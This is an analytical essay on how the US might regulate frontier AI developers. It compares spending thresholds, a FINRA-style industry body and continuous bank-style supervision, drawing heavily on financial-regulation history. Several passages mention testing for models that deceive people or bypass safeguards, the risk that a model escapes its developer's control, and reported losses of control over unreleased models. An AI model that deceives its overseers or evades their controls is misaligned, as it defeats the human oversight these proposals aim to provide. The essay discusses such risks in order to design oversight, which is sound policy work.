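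A lower threshold would cover them for a while. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years and then fall below Anthropic's threshold as well. Anthropic accepts that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on abilities.

The June 2026 executive order already uses a capability threshold for hacking. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold and needs a full review. A law could solve this by using spending to identify which companies to cover, then a short screening test to identify which of their models need a full review. A small company that built a dangerous model cheaply would still avoid review, unless the regulator could also order one based on evidence from other sources.

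### Costs and trust

Approval costs weigh most on small firms. If testing a model cost $20 million, a company that spent $1 billion a year on research would use 2% of its budget, while a start-up that spent $50 million would use 40%. This disparity is the main argument for a financial threshold. Representative Franklin, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the act covered only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". However, 陈 argues that under Anthropic's version, established companies could adapt cheaply while later entrants would face high entry costs. A start-up would pay nothing until it grew large, but investors might hesitate to fund it if it would then face rules its rivals had helped to write.

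The trade group NetChoice objects that mandatory audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FDA and FAA routinely handle such secrets, and the law can punish officials who leak them. A more serious weakness of the July bill was its fine of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than 40 minutes at the rate it reported in February 2026.

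Approval can also help companies sell their products. Leaders of the young aviation industry supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which first required federal safety checks on aircraft, because they thought passengers would not trust flying without such checks. Suppose careful testing adds $2 to the cost of an AI service, and a hospital would pay $3 more for a model it knew to be safe. If the hospital cannot tell which models are safe, it will not pay more, and the careful developer loses $2 on each sale. A certificate that the hospital trusts lets the developer charge for the testing.

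That incentive helps prevent harm that customers fear for themselves, such as bad medical advice or leaked records. It does much less to prevent the use of models to make biological weapons, because a hospital gains little from paying extra to stop a stranger misusing the same model. Companies will tend to spend too little on preventing such misuse even if every customer trusts them, so a regulator would have to require the tests.

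## Stockbrokers' self-regulation: an industry body under a public agency

A government can require safety tests without writing or running them itself. In US stockbroking, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes detailed rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. This kind of body is called a self-regulatory organisation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants one for frontier AI, and the Trump administration has considered a similar plan.

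### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

New York brokers began regulating themselves in 1792, when 24 of them agreed to favour one another in their dealings and charge customers a minimum commission. Congress created the SEC in 1934 but left the stock exchanges to discipline their own members. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as Frazier recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026).

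Many brokers traded outside the exchanges, so no exchange could discipline them. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form associations that would police their members under SEC oversight, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one in 1939. Brokers did not have to join, but the Act let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. An outsider therefore had to buy shares at the price the public paid, and could hardly make a living by reselling them. In 1983 Congress required almost every firm that dealt with the public to join.

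Self-regulation often served the brokers better than their customers. The New York Stock Exchange fixed commissions until the SEC stopped it in 1975. That year Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, reject and rewrite the rules of self-regulatory organisations and to review the penalties they imposed. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on Nasdaq, a market NASD owned, almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half its board seats to people outside the industry.

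In 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokerage firms and became FINRA. Before then, about 200 of the largest firms belonged to both organisations and had to satisfy two sets of examiners. NASD's members approved the merger after NASD promised each of them $35,000.

### How FINRA works

A firm must register with FINRA before it can do securities business with the public, and its sales staff must pass FINRA's exams. FINRA's staff draft a new rule, usually after consulting members, and the board votes on it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, large firms three and medium-sized firms one.

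FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 970 routine examinations in 2025 and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and bar anyone who refuses. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA oversaw 3,184 firms and 639,723 registered people at the end of 2025 (FINRA, 2026). FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion, about 10% less than in the 2025 budget, and revenue of $1.62 billion. About two thirds of the revenue comes from fees that depend on each firm's income, trading volume and number of registered staff. FINRA keeps fines separate and excludes them when setting pay, so its employees have no financial reason to punish firms unfairly. When fees brought in more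 than expected in 2024 and 2025, FINRA returned $150 million to its members.

The table combines the 2025 report with earlier figures from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Restitution to customers | $25.2m | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m | $17.1m |

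FINRA mostly disciplines individuals and rarely shuts down a firm. In six years it barred nearly 1,300 people and expelled 20 firms, or roughly one firm in a thousand each year.

FINRA's enforcement has been declining by some measures. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, although fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Without a single $26 million fine on Robinhood, total fines would have fallen by 15%, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). A partner at the law firm attributed the decline in cases partly to a strong stock market and partly to FINRA's preference for settling problems informally. The figures are also consistent with FINRA having become more lenient toward the firms that fund it.

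Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over small investors (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement department, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

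### Madoff and the edge of FINRA's authority

Bernard Madoff, who had chaired Nasdaq and served on NASD's board, admitted in December 2008 that his investment business was a fraud. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. NASD, and then FINRA, had examined his brokerage regularly for decades.

FINRA's board appointed a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee reported in September 2009 that examiners had come across several facts about Madoff's firm that deserved further inquiry but had not pursued them. It also pointed out that Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, and that the law gave FINRA authority over brokers but not advisers. The advisory business and the brokerage belonged to the same company and occupied the same building.

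The committee was harsher about FINRA's handling of a second fraud, in which Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. At least five sources gave FINRA credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated partly because they were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities. If they did not, FINRA had no authority.

Neither case proves that a public agency would have done better. The SEC had authority over advisers, but its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and never checked whether his trades had taken place. Still, the limits on FINRA's authority gave its examiners a reason to stop asking questions. An AI body with authority only over models about to go on sale would have a similar reason to ignore how a developer uses its models internally.

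### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on 14 July 2026 for a US standards body on the lines of FINRA. It would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
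3. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the US.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

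The industry would pay most of the cost. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that it should include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

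Hassabis's essay leaves some of the hardest decisions open, including who would judge whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory and who could order a slowdown. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, said the plan needed a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory tests, and independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

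### The Treasury plan

The idea was popular with people who seldom agree. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes regulation but thought the plan was better than direct government regulation.

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, describes an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. The body would give AI companies clearer rules after the improvised restrictions of June, and would let Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, help set the standards. Trump had not yet seen the plan. It was unclear how the body would test models, who would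 pay for it or what the SEC would do.

Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's hacking ability. Thomas would build a supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. But CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

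Some conservatives came to support the plan. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that a body like FINRA might suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rule-making, although the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Then on 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By then the Treasury wanted the new body to report to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026).

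The administration has not published the plan or announced a new body. Since late September it has instead promoted its voluntary accord on outside auditors. Hassabis's timetable looks unachievable with less than four weeks of the year left.

### A standards board instead of an agency

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took Trump's post as a warning. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and Gadinis reads the decision as covering all of them except the Federal Reserve. The head of a new AI agency will therefore work for the president, whatever Congress writes into law. A president could use that power to protect a friendly developer or punish a critic.

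Gadinis prefers to build on what companies already do. Microsoft, for example, has an internal office that has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to supply real-time facial recognition for police body cameras. Outsiders cannot tell whether such reviews are thorough, so Gadinis proposes a private board to write standards for frontier developers, and auditors to check that each developer has followed them.

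The model is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a committee in 1973 to write accounting standards and ran it themselves for decades. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it became independent. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments, but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

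A board like this would be hard for a president to control and would give auditors something definite to check, but it could not stop a dangerous model. Accountants reformed their club because the SEC could keep the club's standards out of the world's largest capital market. A company must publish audited accounts to sell shares to the public, but a developer can release a model without an audit. Gadinis's example therefore shows how much a private board depends on a public authority that can keep companies out of a market.

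Thomas hopes to combine independence with enforcement. The president could dismiss the supervisor but not the members of the private board that would write the rules, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. This protection is only partial, because every rule would need the supervisor's approval, and the president could have the supervisor block a rule.

### What the Constitution allows

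The Constitution requires the supervisor's approval. Private bodies can help to regulate, but a public authority must make the final decision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with their miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a new law under which producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

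Courts still enforce this principle. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In November 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court reasoned that expulsion would in effect close the firm.

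Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that under these limits a private AI body with little supervision might be unconstitutional, but close supervision would bring back the delays the body was supposed to avoid. Frazier thinks this has already happened in finance, where the SEC once held its power in reserve but is now "standing in the room". If officials have to review every decision to block a model, they also need staff who can judge the tests, and the shortage of such staff is a main reason for using a private body.

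Frazier proposes that private bodies write and run the tests, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject, such as the health department for biological risks and the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for the tests. Only the government could compel disclosure, fine a developer or block a release, except that a private body could do so if an agency promptly reviewed its decision.

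Leaving punishment to public authorities is sensible and would survive a legal challenge more easily. Dividing the testing by subject is less convincing. The same model can write software and answer questions about viruses, so each frontier model would have to go through several bodies. And no existing department is obviously suited to handle the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

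### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body like FINRA could work but list five problems its designers would have to solve. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published the essay.

An AI industry body first needs independence. If it depended on developers' money, it could lose public trust, as credit-rating agencies did in 2008 after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A majority of public governors helps, but those governors can acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would split the body's work into three parts. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of standards, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a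 record of public service, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the testing.

This would be a cleaner arrangement than FINRA, but it would need outside funding. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that the body did not depend on any one developer. The sums are small by the industry's standards. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so two hundred would cost about $200 million, or 0.05% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent on buildings and equipment in 2025.

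The second problem is the need for secrecy. An AI tester might find something more dangerous to disclose than the fraud a FINRA examiner might find, such as a new way to attack a power grid. Foreign spies would also want to break into a body with early access to every leading model. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. The public would have to trust the ratings without seeing much of the evidence, which makes the body's independence even more important.

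Third, foreign governments may not accept the judgement of an American body that American companies pay for. The essay recommends reserving seats for allies and public-interest groups, and protecting funding for tests of matters such as privacy. Kahn points out that many countries already rely on the US drug regulator's decisions, so they might follow a strict American AI body too. They would have less reason to follow one that appeared to be controlled by the industry.

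The fourth problem is access, because developers now decide which outsiders may test a model, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit to providing both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally. A contract would be an improvement, but FINRA's power to demand documents is stronger because a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

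The last problem is measurement. FINRA's examiners can check whether a firm has enough capital by adding up its assets and debts, but AI testers have no equivalent calculation, and a model may change soon after they finish. The essay recommends certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of giving a model a single pass, and admitting that early results are provisional. This is more honest than a single pass, but a developer can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model, so someone would also have to test the models themselves.

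### What financial crises suggest

Steele (2026) takes a firmer line in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele thinks self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it, and worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The crisis of 2008 supports the first point. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. By September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to avoid bankruptcy. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and said it had shown that voluntary regulation "does not work". FINRA regulated the banks' brokerage businesses at the time. Its rules protected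 customers from dishonest brokers, but the greatest danger came from mortgage investments and borrowing across whole banking groups, which a brokers' association could not control.

An AI body would face a similar limit. It might test each model competently and still miss a danger that arises when millions of agents from different developers interact. Hassabis's proposal does not rule out other regulation, so Steele's argument is mainly a reason for Congress to add other regulation rather than to reject the body.

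### What expulsion would mean in AI

FINRA's threats work because the law bars non-members from the trade. No such law applies to AI developers. NYU Stern observed that the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing, so developers have no licence that could be revoked. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but a member that left could keep selling its models.

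NASD faced the same problem before 1983, and the trade discounts solved it. The table lists some ways to put similar pressure on AI developers. The last two draw on suggestions by Thomas.

| Pressure | What an outsider would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release law | The right to offer frontier models in the US | Congress would have to pass it |
| Rules for cloud companies | Hosting and resale by American companies | Works better for business customers than for individuals |
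| Government purchasing | Federal contracts | Small part of developers' revenue |

Government purchasing could start soonest. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, protected from antitrust law, and then require federal suppliers to meet the standards the developers write. But Anthropic lost its Pentagon business this year because it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its models, and a developer might accept the same loss to avoid a test it disliked. A release law most closely matches compulsory FINRA membership, and Hassabis's fourth step would need one.

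Even a law governing release would leave a gap. A broker that FINRA expels must stop dealing with the public, which is nearly all of its business. But a developer barred from releasing a new model could still train it, use it for its own research and run it inside the company, where this year's most serious incidents began. Thomas would therefore require models for internal use to pass the tests too.

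The threat of expulsion is also less believable when a body has few members. If FINRA expels one of its 3,184 firms, customers can move their accounts to another firm. If an AI body expelled one of the three leading developers, hundreds of millions of people and many businesses could lose a service they depend on, and the developer would know that officials wanted to avoid this. The body would need smaller penalties it was willing to use, such as suspending one model or requiring extra tests.

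An AI industry body could also punish individuals, as FINRA does. Thomas proposes that the employees who sign off a developer's safety tests be licensed by the body. An engineer who could lose that licence would have a personal reason to refuse to sign a misleading report, and could take the licence to another employer after a dispute.

### A club of rivals

Most of FINRA's members are small, and their interests differ. A body for frontier AI might have half a dozen members, all competing for the same customers. Thomas sees an advantage in this, because each developer will want the body to be strict with its rivals. That is plausible when a rule costs one company more than another, but rivalry does not help when all the members would gain from a weak rule or from one that keeps newcomers out.

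Small brokers have three seats on FINRA's board but still complain about their treatment. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* quotes a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department as saying that small firms have long believed FINRA punishes them more harshly than large ones. The number of small firms fell from 3,048 to 2,832, and FINRA itself lists regulatory costs among the likely reasons for the industry's growing concentration.

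Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. This would spare most newcomers, but Hassabis would let the industry body set the threshold. Established developers could set it low enough to catch a rising competitor, or choose benchmarks on which their own next models would not count as frontier models. Thomas would therefore give the decision to the public supervisor. Thomas would also bring start-ups that build frontier models into the body early enough to vote on its rules, and replace the founding companies' guaranteed seats with elections once there are enough members. A few seats for newer firms, like those for small brokers, would also be useful.

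The power to coordinate a slowdown raises the same concern. Public supervision might protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust lawsuits. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust case against the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had authority over them. That precedent is encouraging for developers who want to slow down for safety, but brokers had used the fixed commissions to overcharge investors for generations. Before approving a slowdown, a supervisor would need to see evidence of the danger, set an end date and check that the limits did not simply preserve the leading developers' positions.

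Open models are the hardest case. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 three days after Hassabis published his plan, and it rivalled more expensive American models. Hassabis's rules would cover such a model, but expulsion would not affect a foreign developer that never joined, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Thomas would put the duty on American companies that offer open models to others. They could use only models from a public register and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. The supervisor would test the registered models at public expense.

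Thomas would have the supervisor write these rules instead of the industry body. The body's members sell access to closed models and would gain customers if a free competitor failed its test. Hassabis's promise of board seats for open-source representatives would give that competitor's supporters a voice, but the companies with the most to gain from a failure would still pay for the tests.

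## Bank supervision: officials assigned to each large firm

Government examiners stay at the largest American banks all year, whereas FINRA's examiners visit a brokerage, write their report and leave. Under this arrangement, called *continuous supervision*, each bank has its own team of officials with broad access to information. They read internal reports, question executives and choose what to investigate next. Nuclear power stations similarly have resident inspectors. Some researchers want the same for frontier AI developers, and a draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators at these companies.

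Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has supervised national banks since 1863. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own the largest banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

### Rules and judgement

Banks have to follow detailed rules on capital and liquidity. Capital rules make shareholders put up enough of their own money to absorb losses. Liquidity rules make the bank hold enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly, to pay depositors who withdraw their money. Supervisors can also object to something that no rule forbids.

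Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) why banks need both rules and supervisors. Nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's smoke. The rules therefore set requirements for things regulators can measure, such as capital, and banks adapt to them. Early international rules required capital against promises to lend for more than a year, but not against promises of a year or less, so banks soon made a great many promises for just under a year. They were obeying the rule while taking more risk than its drafters had expected, and it took supervisors with access to the banks to notice.

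For most of its first century, the OCC could warn a bank or close it but had few options in between. In 1966 Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines and a common system of examination.

### Capital, stress tests and living wills

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion. Shareholders have put up $6 billion, and the bank owes the other $94 billion to depositors and lenders. The capital rule gives each type of asset a weight that reflects how likely borrowers are to default. The last column shows what the bank would lose in an imaginary recession.

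| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Loss in recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | $20bn | 0% | $0bn | $0bn |
| Home mortgages | $40bn | 50% | $20bn | $1.0bn |
| Business loans | $40bn | 100% | $40bn | $3.2bn |
| Total | $100bn | | $60bn | $4.2bn |

The bank has $6 billion of capital against $60 billion of weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. The basic minimum is 4.5%, so the bank appears to have plenty of capital.

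In a stress test, the Federal Reserve calculates how much capital a large bank would have left after a severe recession. If this bank earned $1.2 billion during the recession and lost $4.2 billion, its capital would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, or from 10% to 5%. The Federal Reserve adds that five-point drop to the 4.5% minimum, so the bank must hold at least 9.5%, or $5.7 billion, before any recession begins. The real calculation also allows for dividends and adds a surcharge for the biggest banks.

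A stress test can only reveal dangers that are in the scenario. Before 2023, the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios generally assumed that interest rates would fall, so they could not identify a bank that rising rates would ruin. Large banks have also pressed to see the scenarios in advance. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would seek public comment on them, which Tarullo notes gives banks an early look at the test. AI developers would have the same reason to ask to see their tests in advance.

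Since the 2008 crisis, the largest banks have also had to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue and without cutting off services such as payments. Regulators can reject a plan that is not credible, and in 2016 they rejected those of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. A frontier developer's plan might cover who would guard the model weights if the company went bankrupt, and how a hospital that relied on its model could switch to another.

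### A supervisor's year

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. Each team starts the year by deciding which of the bank's risks deserve the most attention. It then spends most of its time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business lines and its own risk controls. Supervisors also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists on a trading desk, and ask how they became comfortable with a particular decision.

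A few times a year, the team examines one subject in depth, such as how the bank approves commercial mortgages. Examiners mainly check whether the bank has a sound process for controlling its risks. If they doubt what managers tell them, they check the loan files. Other examinations cover the same subject at several banks at once, which can reveal that one bank is unusually careless or that all of them are taking the same risk.

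When supervisors find a problem, they tell the bank privately, in a letter listing "matters requiring attention". Each bank also gets confidential ratings, usually once a year. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from expanding into new businesses. If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can ask for a written agreement, issue a public order, fine the bank or remove executives. They can also hold up a merger, so banks with a deal pending often fix problems quickly.

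Confidentiality makes banks more willing to share bad news. It also means the public rarely learns how good the supervisors are until a bank fails.

### Before the 2008 crisis

Washington Mutual, which failed in September 2008, was the largest bank ever to fail in the US. A Senate investigation later found that its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there in five years. The office kept asking for improvements but did not force the bank to make them. Fees from Washington Mutual made up between 12% and 15% of the office's budget. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

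Supervisors who tried to restrain lending met political resistance. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to make banks more careful about commercial property loans. Tarullo writes that members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would hurt growth, and held a hearing that September. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Timothy Long, the OCC's chief examiner, said afterwards that telling people to stop lending is hard at the height of a boom.

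Some of the deference came from inside the agencies. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported that staff were afraid to speak up and too willing to accept what banks told them. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had much more power by 2023, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still failed. The bank served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size in a few years. The government insures deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. Depositors with uninsured money had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

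SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default. But a bond that pays a low rate of interest loses value when newer bonds pay more. Given the average duration of SVB's securities, each percentage-point rise in rates cut their value by roughly 6%, and rates rose steeply in 2022. SVB could leave these losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. At the end of the year it reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

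The Federal Reserve's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, found that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The table combines the review's timeline with Tarullo's account of the final days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | SVB passes $100 billion in assets and moves to a team that supervises larger banks |
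| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about liquidity |
| May 2022 | They issue three more, about the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They lower the bank's management rating and start drafting an agreement on repairs |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding about interest-rate risk |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and tries to raise capital |
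| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | Depositors are expected to withdraw another $100 billion, and regulators close the bank |

Supervisors had spent seven months drafting the agreement and were still working on it when Silicon Valley Bank failed after a two-day run by depositors.

A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong in the SVB case. Tarullo thinks the supervisors concentrated on SVB's procedures for managing liquidity and gave too little attention to how vulnerable the bank was. When SVB's own models gave bad results, it changed the models' assumptions and carried on as before, and supervisors did not respond firmly. SVB also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

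### Is supervision fit for purpose?

Critics from both parties blamed supervisors for the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo argues that even well-led agencies will keep having supervisory failures like this because of how supervision works.

Political pressure is part of the problem. In normal times almost everyone wants more lending, and few people campaign for stricter bank supervision. The public becomes angry only after a crisis, when it is too late to prevent it. Supervisors are more exposed to this pressure than rule-writers because so much of their work depends on discretion.

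Bank assets have also grown faster than the number of examiners. The combined assets of the five largest holding companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The number of OCC examiners grew by about 27% over the same period. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

Tarullo argues that senior officials cannot easily see whether an examiner is doing a good job, so they impose checklists and reviews. These make supervision more consistent, but they discourage examiners from using their own judgement, which is the reason for having supervisors as well as rules. Banks can then face many petty demands while a serious danger goes unnoticed.

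Tarullo acknowledges that the evidence from SVB has limits. Reviews of failed banks leave out the banks that supervisors saved, and a decision that looks foolish afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. Broader studies are more encouraging. Supervisors pay closer attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared these banks with similar banks that did not get extra attention, and found that the closely watched banks took less risk and grew no more slowly. Supervision seems to make banks safer on average, though it does not reliably prevent individual disasters.

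### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a similar system for AI. Congress would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, interview staff and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass on good safety practices between developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

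Supervision appeals to Wills because it would let the government learn about the technology before writing detailed rules for it. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), observes that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability, but often use it effectively.

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough for a complex, fast-moving industry where the stakes are high, and stresses the value of continuous attention. Periodic checks can miss what a developer does with a model before release. In a September letter, ARI and other advocacy groups told senators that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. A resident team would have had a chance to find the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon did, and would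 have known enough to judge how serious it was.

Continuous supervision is also harder to game than a known test, which a company can train its model to pass, because a supervisor may ask for any document or repeat any experiment. But access is not enough. Supervisors at SVB could see the bank changing its models' assumptions and did little about it.

This is affordable because there are few frontier AI developers. If the government assigned a team of 20 to each of six developers, it would need 120 people. Thomas estimated that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the teams would cost $120 million a year, which the developers could pay through fees, as national banks do. A government could not do this for every company that builds an app on someone else's model.

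An AI supervisor would still have to decide which companies to supervise. Wills suggests computing power as one possible measure, but some of this year's leading models used less than the thresholds in existing laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach suits supervision well, because bank examiners are responsible for the whole bank, whatever products it sells, and an AI team could likewise follow a developer from one model to the next.

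### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

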